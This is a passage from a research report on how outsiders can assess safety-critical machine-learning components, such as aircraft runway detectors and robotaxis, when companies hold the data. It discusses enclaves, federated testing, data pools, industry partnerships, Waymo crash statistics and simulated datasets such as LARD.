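The easiest protection is to reveal less. If the laboratory answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, the margin for 100 submissions falls back to 2.0 points, because the developer has heard only "fail" before each new attempt and could have fixed the whole series in advance. Armato and colleagues took a similar approach by allowing three entries per participant in the final phase and withholding all scores until it ended. A custodian with a large archive can also draw new cases each time, although two random draws of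 10,000 from 100,000 landings would have about 1,000 in common.

But a bare "fail" doesn't help the developer fix the camera. A breakdown by weather and light would, but it also reveals more about the test set. One solution is to keep two hidden sets, one for detailed feedback during development and another for a single final test, as in MIDRC's competition.

### Secure enclaves

In a secure enclave, researchers work directly with the data but cannot take them away. TRB describes a physical enclave as a room or set of rooms with security rules that prevent anyone from removing or copying restricted data. A remote enclave prevents this with electronic and physical controls. The Virginia Tech facility that holds the face video from SHRP 2, the American study of ordinary driving, is a physical enclave.

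*Lessons learned from naturalistic driving data processing in a secure data enclave* reports that visiting researchers processed 15,379 videos in the enclave in one month to find out whether more visible pedestrian crossings work. The project studied road markings rather than a learned component, but the same arrangement would suit an assessor who wanted to see the scenes in which a pedestrian detector fails.

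An enclave lets an assessor watch the recordings, check labels and look for causes, rather than only receive a score. The company must trust the assessor more, because the assessor can remember what its engineers chose to record. The assessor has to travel there and use the computers in the room.

### Federated evaluation

When several organisations hold data that none will send to a custodian, the component can be sent to each organisation instead. In federated evaluation, each data holder runs the same finished component on its own cases and returns only the results, which a coordinator combines. MedPerf, an open platform run by the industry consortium MLCommons, does this for medical AI. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that test scores contain far less information about patients than the updates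 that hospitals exchange when they train a model together.

The largest published example is a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, with 2,625 test cases in total. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much its outline overlapped a reference outline. The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did worse at some and failed badly on individual patients. The top models had similar scores at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions, which a test at a single hospital would not have shown.

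The main difficulty was coordination. Setting up the software took several weeks of emails, log files and video calls, and technical problems kept five institutions from running all the models. Computing time was a smaller problem, since running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor. Airlines with different computers would probably have similar problems.

Federated evaluation protects the data but exposes the component, because the developer has to send it to other people's computers. A newer version uses processors that keep a program and its data encrypted in memory and prove cryptographically which code is running. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf has been available on such machines since August 2026. Neither the participants nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during a test.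 In one example from the brain tumour work, a model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another.

The same technique has worked for a commercial language model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, while Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers. The American government's AI standards centre is studying such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit, under an agreement announced in March (CAISI, 2026). A supplier that will not reveal its runway network and an airline that will not release its recordings could in principle use the same arrangement.

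### Data pools run by a third party

Competing companies sometimes give their records to an organisation they all trust, which analyses the combined records and publishes totals. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) does this for cars. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes it as a voluntary arrangement between carmakers and the regulator. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, operates it.

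MITRE joins carmakers' records of which vehicles have automatic emergency braking with police records of which vehicles crash. Its second study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. It found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by up to 52% in newer models, but systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 9% (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025).

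No single carmaker could have produced these figures from its own records. They are useful for deciding whether the technology is worth having, but because they combine many manufacturers' systems, a researcher can't use them to find out whether one company's pedestrian detector is worse than the rest, or why.

MITRE has a similar role in Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) own data with airlines' confidential safety records, manufacturers' data and public sources. According to ASIAS, MITRE holds the airline records in de-identified form. ASIAS's *About* page says a joint safety team reviews the integrity and relevance of each analysis. For the runway camera, a pool like this could show how often aircraft land in particular conditions, which a developer must know to weight test results, but it would not supply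 labelled pictures.

Access to data also does not guarantee that anyone will use them well. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* criticises the FAA for not sufficiently analysing data that showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near Reagan National Airport.

### What outsiders still cannot check

Someone who receives only a score has to trust the labels used to calculate it. Zenk and colleagues could check some of their labels because 16 of the 32 institutions shared cases after the competition. They found major errors in 125 of those 1,201 cases (10.4%), such as empty outlines, duplicate scans and blood marked as tumour. Removing these cases hardly changed the results, perhaps because the training data contained some of the same mistakes. That is not very reassuring, since a model that has learned a labelling mistake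 scores higher for repeating it. Doctors had also produced many of the reference outlines by correcting the output of earlier models, and this may have favoured models similar to those.

An agreement can give an independent expert the right to inspect a random selection of labels. The custodian can also look first at the cases where a good model's prediction differs most from the label. In the brain tumour data, the 20% of cases with the largest differences contained 54% of the major errors.

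Finding the cause of a failure usually requires the image and details of how it was made. Zenk and colleagues could describe typical mistakes only for the scans they held centrally, and they name missing images and background details as a main limit on their analysis. If the runway camera failed at one airline and not at another, the reason might be the weather, a dirty lens or a labelling error, and an assessor could not tell which from the two scores. The assessor should therefore ask to view the images from those failures in an enclave, or at least to receive the details recorded with each image.

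The fairness of the sample is harder to establish. A custodian that depends on airlines for recordings might leave out embarrassing landings, and in a federated test each airline chooses which of its own cases to use. Encrypted processors do not help, because they prove which code ran, not where the cases came from. Even an honest custodian has to make debatable choices. Armato and colleagues matched their patients to everyone in the United States who had tested positive for Covid, and acknowledge that hospital patients might have been a better match for the people who get such X-rays.

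Outsiders can judge the custodian's choice of test cases only if the custodian publishes its sampling rules and the number of cases in each condition. An auditor with access to the whole archive could then check whether the custodian followed the rules. Without an auditor, a researcher can still learn a little by submitting a component with a known weakness. If a network that always fails in low sun gets a good score, the test set probably contains few landings in low sun.

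## What do researchers gain and give up?

A researcher who works with a company can find out why a camera failed at one airline, which a custodian's score rarely explains. Tambon and colleagues favor such partnerships because companies could provide practical datasets, and because adapting methods to one industrial partner's constraints at a time is more realistic in the short term than developing uniform safety standards. They expect case studies that combine several methods to lead gradually toward universal standards.

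Tambon and colleagues name DEEL as an initiative to encourage. They had a stake in this conclusion, since Thales Canada, Bell Textron, CAE and Bombardier helped fund their review through DEEL. They disclose the funding on the first page and declare no conflict of interest.

Their counts only partly support the argument. Companies wrote, co-wrote or funded about 40% of the 217 papers, yet only about a fifth of the datasets came from aviation or driving. One possible reason is that the team identified company involvement from authors' affiliations and industrial grants, and a grant may not include data. Researchers who want recordings have to negotiate for them separately.

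### Do results from single partners add up?

Working with one company at a time helps the whole field only if the results from one company are useful to others. Factory inspection is a good test of this because researchers have tried similar methods on public images and on images from real production. Most inspection is for quality, but it can also affect safety, since a missed crack in a brake part could kill someone.

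The standard public benchmark, MVTec AD, contains pictures of good and defective products. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports scores above 99.9% on it. The score is the probability that a method rates a random picture of a defective product as more suspicious than a random picture of a good one, so guessing would give 50%. But methods that rely heavily on artificially generated defects failed on two more complex datasets, VAD and VIADUCT. In some cases, higher-resolution pictures raised the score by 1.7 to 2.9 points, far more than the less than 0.1 point left to gain on MVTec AD.

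Three other studies point the same way:

- Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, tested several foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that need no training for each product. The team came from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Bosch. All the models did well on public benchmarks, and all failed on the real industrial pictures.
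- At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, ran 19 methods on pictures of manufactured parts with reflective surfaces and subtle defects. The results were less stable than those usually reported for MVTec AD and depended heavily on how the team prepared the pictures. No method was reliable in all conditions.
- *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) compares methods for finding faults in solar panels. Every method did worse on a private industrial dataset than on a public one, and one did much worse. However, the new method that the paper proposes had a larger lead over a rival on the industrial data. An easy public benchmark can therefore hide real differences between methods as well as real weaknesses.

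All four studies suggest that a high score on public data is weak evidence of how a method will perform in a factory. None identifies a method that other companies could adopt with confidence. The lessons that carry over from one partner to the next are mostly about what goes wrong and how to test for it.

Evidence that a method works across companies accumulates slowly. If a method works at all five companies that try it, and those companies are a random sample of the industry, the zero-failure formula still gives a 95% upper limit of 45% on the share of companies where the method fails. Real partners are not a random sample, because they are companies that chose to take part. Each new partner provides stronger evidence if researchers finalize the method before seeing that partner's data and choose partners whose equipment and conditions differ.

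### What researchers gain

The clearest gain is access to engineers who know what the data mean. Four of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said they lacked guidelines or processes for selecting training data, partly because teams relied on habits they had not properly documented. An outsider who received only the recordings could not look up why the team had chosen them.

Engineers do not always know what their data should cover. Six interviewees said that requirements for the data's variety or criteria for its completeness were missing. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another had a requirement to collect data in "varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Learning about such questions is a second gain for researchers, because answers would help a team that is building a product. A researcher who worked only with CIFAR would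 be unlikely to come across them.

Partnerships also bring money, as DEEL's budget shows, and they can give researchers a say in standards. The RAVE checklist, for instance, sets out good practice for comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. Researchers from the robotaxi company Waymo, universities and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, helped write it. Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard. The company gains influence too, because it is helping to write the rules by which others will judge it.

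### Secrecy between partners

Researchers may not get everything they need from a partnership, because the partner may not have it. Heyn and colleagues recruited from five companies, ranging from a local start-up to a multinational communications company. They found 17 challenges in six groups: unexplained decisions, missing conditions for runtime checks, missing guidelines for choosing data, the computing resources that monitors need, unclear operating conditions and unsuitable safety standards.

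Heyn and colleagues trace several problems to the protection of intellectual property. A supplier keeps the details of its neural network secret, so the company that buys it cannot see the network's inner states. Without that information, engineers cannot work out how a fault would arise and spread. They also cannot relate the network's confidence scores to its actual performance, which makes it hard to set limits for a runtime monitor or specify how varied the training data should be.

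The later steps of this explanation are less convincing than the earlier ones. If a supplier's runway network gives its estimates confidence scores, an aircraft maker with labelled landings can measure how often estimates scored at 90% are wrong, even if it cannot see inside the network. But secrecy does prevent the aircraft maker from finding out why the network is overconfident in low sun. The evidence is also thin, because Heyn and colleagues base the link between secrecy and the "black box" on two remarks by one interviewee. They recommend avoiding restrictive intellectual property protection, and they knew of no earlier study of its effect on safety cases.

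Before signing a contract, a researcher should ask which parts of the system came from suppliers and how much of them the company itself is allowed to see. A supplier that refuses to share its neural network may still agree to list the conditions covered in training, or to let an independent expert examine the network on its premises.

### What researchers give up

Most obviously, researchers can lose control over publication, since some contracts let the company delay a paper or delete parts of it. Nobody can measure how often companies remove unfavourable findings, because a deleted finding leaves no trace. Researchers can agree with the company in advance on what counts as confidential, and can also ask for the right to publish after a fixed review period, even if the company has not replied.

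Results from closed data are also hard to reproduce. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025), a review of research on managing self-driving taxi fleets, cites several studies that used data nobody else can obtain. Researchers often don't report how they cleaned and simplified their data, which makes a fair comparison difficult even when the data are public. Public data can also disappear. Many studies use a road network in Shenzhen from a competition that the ride-hailing company DiDi ran in 2016, but the data are no longer on the original website.

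The usual remedy is to release derived data. For the runway camera, the company could publish a table with one row per landing that gives the weather, the light, the error at each corner and whether the monitor raised an alarm. Anyone could recalculate the failure rates without seeing the images, but they could not check the labels, so the contract should also allow independent replication inside the company. A researcher with no part in the project would visit, draw a new random sample, label it again and rerun the network. If 300 randomly chosen landings contained no serious labelling errors, the researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all landings had one. A custodian should keep a copy of the data in case the company deletes its own.

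A company can also influence a result, even unintentionally, through the data it hands over. Heyn and colleagues had a similar problem with interviewees, because they relied on company contacts to suggest them and could not choose from a list of employees. In the earlier runway example, if the company left out every landing on a wet runway in low sun, the overall failure rate would fall only from 1.2% to 1.0%. Nobody would notice from that figure that the most dangerous condition was missing.

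A researcher can preregister the study by depositing a dated public plan before anyone runs the network. The plan defines what counts as a failure, the sampling rule and the analysis. The sampling rule should draw landings at random from the complete flight log, not from a folder the company has prepared. If the company later stops the project, the plan at least shows that a test was under way, but it can't reveal recordings the company deleted before the project began.

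Dependence on the funder is harder to deal with. A doctoral student whose salary and data come from the same company has a reason to avoid studying the company's weakest product. One solution is for a public body or a consortium to pay the salary while the company supplies only the data. The Karlsruhe and Bosch study shows that company employees do help publish negative results, but the failures were in general-purpose models, which probably made them easier to publish than a fault in one of Bosch's own products.

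Partnerships also delay the start of research, as AITHENA's unfinished arrangement with Siemens shows. Researchers can lose less time by using a standard contract and asking early for a few sample recordings, which they can use to write and test their code while the lawyers negotiate.

### Robotaxi safety studies by the company itself

Waymo's research on its own robotaxis is a difficult case, because the company operates the vehicles, holds the data and employs many of the researchers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. Gizmodo, citing a report by Bloomberg, objected that Waymo employees had co-written much of the research the company highlights.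 Waymo replied that the papers had passed peer review and that researchers could get the raw data.

Those raw data are derived files rather than sensor recordings. Waymo publishes its mileage by city and by smaller area, its comparisons with human drivers, and a list that matches each crash in its analysis to a report in NHTSA's public database. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it also keeps links to older versions of the files, so researchers can see how the figures have changed.

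From the files, researchers can see, for example, that the 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because a count of 3 could be partly due to chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to about 90%.

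#### An independent check

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) repeated the comparison with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 crash records that companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024, and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They then excluded two incidents with incomplete descriptions and any that did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736.

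Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, so the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

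This result does not suggest that Waymo's researchers had exaggerated. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, they had found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injuries. The studies cover different periods and use different methods, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

The check was not completely independent. IIHS paid for it, but Teoh and Kidd had written the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". More importantly, Waymo supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance prices, also relies on Waymo's published mileage.

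Only a very large error in these data would reverse the result. Waymo's rate would equal that of human drivers if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, or had been in about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64.

The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and use different comparison groups. IIHS used human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts, so Waymo's method is probably fairer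 to its cars. Others can test that choice using Waymo's mileage by area.

#### What outsiders could not check

| Subject | Open to outsiders | Held by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Number of crashes | Reports filed with NHTSA | Evidence of any crash it did not report |
| Mileage | Waymo's totals by area | Vehicle logs, and for other companies most or all mileage |
| Severity | Injury and air bag entries, police reports | Sensor data behind its estimates of impact |
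| Cause | Points of contact, an edited description | Video and the deleted text |
| Safety of new software | General account of the method | Test results in the safety case |

IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or no mileage data. Even for Waymo, it could not calculate rates for wet roads, darkness or cars with passengers. About 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but Waymo's cars may drive more at night. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces the number of people who could be injured.

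Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had some text removed, and companies had removed a few entirely. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured other problems with company-written descriptions. Jang had a language model sort the descriptions into the federal crash categories and compared the results with the separate coded entries in each report. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model reached the same conclusion from the descriptions in only 7 of them. Of 512 crashes for which the coded entries named a police agency, the model classed 237 as too minor to report because the description never mentioned the police.

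Companies also fill in the forms differently, which causes further errors. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes marked "none" gets 456 from 2021 to 2024, and 455 of them are Waymo's. Companies also tow their own cars after minor damage that stops the automation, so a tow doesn't always mean the crash was serious.

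Jang's main analysis compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it does not need mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones (0.19 to 0.56 times as large, depending on the definitions). So did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers.

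Better reporting would solve several of these problems. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and want NHTSA to forbid the removal of whole descriptions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. An auditor could also compare the reported mileage and crashes with a random sample of vehicle logs. This would be especially useful given that Cruise left out of its reports that a pedestrian had been dragged.

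None of this would show whether the next version of the software is safe before it goes on the road. Waymo says its crash statistics are not meant to establish whether a system is "safe enough", and that it decides this through its safety framework and safety case. To check that decision, an outside researcher would have to rerun a sample of the tests inside the company, on scenarios the company did not choose.

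## Can synthetic or public data stand in?

Researchers who cannot work inside a company can generate pictures in a simulator or use published data. For the runway camera, the obvious choice is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset from Airbus, the engineering company Scalian, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) write that they knew of no public collection of runway pictures from a forward-looking camera. Companies did have such recordings. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes video that Airbus collected on 400 flights over two years and still uses for its own projects. LARD consists mostly of synthetic pictures, even though Airbus engineers helped create it.

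### How LARD works

The synthetic pictures come from Google Earth Studio, which uses satellite images to draw the view from any point. The team enters the coordinates of a runway's four corners once, and software labels every picture of that runway. It calculates where each corner is relative to the camera. A corner *x* metres to the right of the camera and *z* metres ahead of it appears *f* × *x*/*z* pixels to the right of the picture's centre, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels.

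| Part of LARD | Pictures | Runways | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, for training | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| Synthetic, for testing | 2,221 | 79 | 40 |
| Real, for testing | 103 | 38 | 36 |

The real pictures are stills from landing videos on the web. The team got permission to use the videos and marked the corners by hand, so there were only 103 pictures at first. The catalogue entry for *LARD* now lists more than 1,800. The videos do not record the aircraft's position, so the dataset gives the time to landing as a rough substitute for distance.

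*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses LARD to work out how a developer can turn operating conditions into requirements for images. It starts with a cone of permitted approaches, defined by six ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and banked by no more than 10 degrees. The projection that produces the labels also shows where in the image a runway can appear under these conditions.

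Experts then listed what a person looks for in such a picture. A runway must have four sides, a clear edge and certain markings. Tyre marks may help, but the network should find the runway without them, and the colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. Cars or a central barrier suggest a motorway. The team set four requirements for the dataset and checked LARD against them.

| Requirement | Check | Result |
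|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Plot the aircraft's positions and the airports | Positions throughout the cone, airports around the world |
| Representativeness | Compare the runway's place, shape and size in training and test pictures | Mostly similar, but few pictures from close to the runway |
| Accuracy | Calculate the labels by projection | Accepted for synthetic pictures |
| Suitability of the source | Compare synthetic pictures with what a real camera would record | Left for future work |

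The last row matters most for deciding whether synthetic pictures can replace real ones. Cappi and colleagues also restricted the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. That is reasonable for a demonstration, and they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which removes the restriction. In a real project, however, the conditions in which the aircraft has to land should determine the choice of tool.

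*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by other researchers, compared 12,212 of the training pictures with the six ranges and found that only 7,868, or about 64%, were inside the cone. The plots did not reveal this because a plot can show pictures in every part of the cone even if a third of the dataset lies outside it. The count was possible because LARD publishes the aircraft's position and angles for each synthetic picture, which is a good argument for public data.

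### LARD 2.0 and the style of a simulator

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original cone because that cone allowed unrealistic landings. It also added airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic. It has about 110,000 synthetic pictures of 260 airports from five sources: Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS, Bing Maps, X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. One file specifies the aircraft's position, the airport and the time, and each source draws its own version of the scene.

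Runway positions differ by a few metres between sources. A LARD 2.0 image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. An error of 3 metres in a corner's position therefore moves its label by less than half a pixel from 6 kilometres away, but by almost 10 pixels from 280 metres. To avoid such errors, the team measured the corners separately in each source.

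They then trained eleven detectors that differed only in their training pictures. Five used one source each, five used four, and one used all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on other X-Plane pictures but badly on those from every other source. Because the sources draw the same planned scenes, most of this difference probably comes from the way X-Plane draws them, which suggests that a detector can learn a simulator's style as well as the appearance of runways.

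Bougacha and colleagues tested the detectors only on synthetic pictures, so their results show how well a detector works on pictures from a new simulator, but not on pictures from a real camera. Other teams have compared detector performance on synthetic and real pictures.

### How large is the gap?

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulated and real data is to train a network on synthetic images and test it on real ones. *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (2026) reports such a test for a system that estimates a drone's orientation. The network learned from synthetic silhouettes and was tested on 77,077 real infrared images. None of these were used in training, so every score on them measures the transfer from simulation to reality. The team needed a hardware testbed to obtain the correct orientations for the real images.

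*YOLO-RWY* (2024) reports the average precision of a runway detector trained only on LARD's synthetic pictures. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more runways, draws tighter boxes around them and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 76.0 on synthetic pictures, 61.1 on ordinary real ones and 41.3 on difficult real ones. Further training on real pictures raised the last score to 57.9.

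Unrealistic pictures may not explain all of the difference. When the team doubled the width and height of the detector's input pictures, the score on all real pictures rose from 57.8 to 70.7. The real pictures may also show harder landings than the synthetic ones. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to recreate each real landing in the simulator and compare the two pictures.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had access to private Airbus recordings for *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. They trained detectors on 1,000 real pictures from 19 airports, on 10,000 X-Plane pictures from 199 airports, or on both. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime pictures and 200 real night pictures from eight other airports. The training data included no real night pictures.

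| Training pictures | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Domain adaptation here adds a penalty during training that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways in the same way. It improved results by less than one point, which could easily be chance with 200 pictures from eight airports.

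The synthetic night pictures appear to have helped a great deal. But the training data for the detectors that used synthetic pictures also covered ten times as many airports, and Chigot and colleagues do not report a night score for a detector trained only on synthetic daytime pictures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of airports. Even the best night score was more than 20 points below the same detector's daytime score.

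The detector trained only on X-Plane pictures did about as well by day as the one trained on real pictures. This is surprising because in LARD 2.0, training on X-Plane alone gave the worst results on other sources. The two teams used different detectors and different X-Plane pictures, and Chigot and colleagues started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Still, a detector's score on a second simulator seems to predict its score on real pictures poorly. Chigot and colleagues could measure the score on real pictures only because Airbus had flown an aircraft with cameras to the airports.

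### Comparing the pictures themselves

Researchers can also compare real and simulated pictures without testing a detector on them. A common measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, uses a trained network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features. It then compares the average (*μ*) and the spread (*σ*) of the features in the two sets. For a single feature, the squared distance is

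*d*² = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)²

The full version also takes into account how the features vary together.

This measure can miss the differences that matter for safety. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary landings, but an average of 5 in the 1% of landings on wet runways in low sun. A simulator that leaves out those landings and reproduces the others perfectly has a squared distance of 0.016 from reality. A simulator that includes them but makes every picture slightly too bright, shifting the feature by 0.5, has a squared distance of 0.25. The second simulator would score about 15 times worse, although it is probably more useful for a safety assessment.

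Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, propose a more specific measure for their landing simulator. They separate the pictures by stage of the approach and by type of airport (coastal, mountainous, desert or urban). A simulated picture of a coastal airport should resemble real pictures of coastal airports more than real pictures of the other types. The measure would reveal, for example, a simulator whose mountainous airports look like desert ones. They do not offer it as a safety threshold, and a good result would not show that a detector makes the same mistakes on real and simulated pictures.

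### Hazards that nobody modelled

Developers can narrow the gap by adding real pictures, combining several simulators or varying the simulated scenes far more than real scenes vary. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) describes the last method, known as domain randomisation, for a drone that looks for a safe place to land. The team varied the light, sensor noise and shapes in a synthetic city, and reports high precision on real aerial pictures for the types of object that matter most for safety.

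None of these methods helps with a hazard that is missing from both the simulator and the real pictures. Suppose smoke drifts across the runway in one landing in 1,000, the camera fails in half of those landings, and nobody has put smoke into the simulator. Smoke then adds 5 failures per 10,000 real landings. A million simulated landings without a failure would suggest a failure rate of at most 3 in a million, and more simulated landings would only make that estimate look more precise. A random sample of 3,000 real landings would have a 95% chance of including at least one with smoke.

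A simulator can reveal failures its developers did not expect, such as a network failing when low sun and wet asphalt occur together, even if they modelled the two separately. But they must first have modelled each condition realistically. Google does not disclose how Earth Studio merges and adjusts its satellite images, so LARD's creators could not rule out that this processing had introduced biases into their pictures.

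### TaxiNet: sharing the component instead of the data

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Its network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. Boeing gave the network to researchers in Berkeley without describing which pictures it had used for training. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

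For *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), researchers varied the conditions in X-Plane and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds in each run. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and used these failures to retrain the network. They also suspected that a tyre mark on the runway might confuse the network, and had to write an add-on to draw one before they could test this. The mark had almost no effect.

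Simulation was useful here because it showed what the network's errors did to the aircraft. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the steering rule for a similar system:

steering angle = −0.74 × *distance from centreline* − 0.44 × *heading error*

The system steers using the network's estimates. If a shadow makes the network place the aircraft 2 metres too far to the left throughout the run, the system will steer until the estimated distance is zero, and the aircraft will settle 2 metres to the right of the centreline. If the 2-metre errors alternate between left and right, they may largely cancel out. A test on separate pictures would give the same average error size in both cases.

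Researchers have also tried to prove that the aircraft in this second system will never leave the runway, but they had to simplify the pictures to make the proof manageable. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), an earlier team shrank colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, reducing each from 216,000 numbers to 128. The team also replaced the network that generated the pictures with a smaller one. The proof therefore concerned a small network that imitated a larger one, which imitated a simulator's pictures of one runway in Washington State.

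Much of the other work on this task uses the same runway and simulator. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) used its own X-Plane images because operating a real aircraft would have cost too much. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) looks for sequences of disturbances that would push the simulated aircraft off course. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) describes a public X-Plane dataset with 55,000 scenarios each for morning, afternoon, overcast and night.

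A common task lets researchers compare methods fairly, and Boeing did not have to release any recordings. But 220,000 simulated scenarios provide little evidence about other airports. The Berkeley researchers also could not check whether the conditions in which TaxiNet failed were missing from Boeing's training data.

### Other public collections

Some public collections contain records of failures instead of pictures. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at American universities, set up DR-AIR, a repository for AI reliability data, in 2025. The data they discuss include the Californian records of self-driving test cars mentioned earlier, counts of pictures that classifiers got wrong under attack, and detection errors in a simulated vehicle. Most of the data come from public records, university experiments or simulation.

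DR-AIR is intended for people who develop statistical models of failure, such as one that estimates whether failures become rarer as a fleet covers more miles. A researcher could develop the model on DR-AIR's data and later apply it to a company's failure log.

Two collections from 2026 come closer to real operations. PilotBench has 38 hours of flight data, and InspecSafe-V1 has data from 41 industrial inspection robots. Both are useful for comparing methods beyond simulated scenes, but they are small for a safety claim. Even if PilotBench consisted entirely of two-minute final approaches, it would contain 1,140 of them, enough to support a limit of about one failure in 380 landings. If the 41 robots were a random sample and none had a particular fault, up to 7% of all such robots could still have it.

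IRT Saint Exupéry also offers images for space rendezvous, in which one spacecraft approaches another. Both rendezvous and landing require estimating a camera's position relative to a target, so a method for checking such estimates might work for both. A failure rate measured on one task would not apply to the other, because a satellite in orbit looks very different from a runway.

### What still takes data from the real system

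| Step | What substitutes can do | What the real system must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and comparing methods | Most of the work | A final check that the best method is still the best |
| Rehearsing the assessment | Test the code, the sampling rules and the report | A few sample recordings in the right format |
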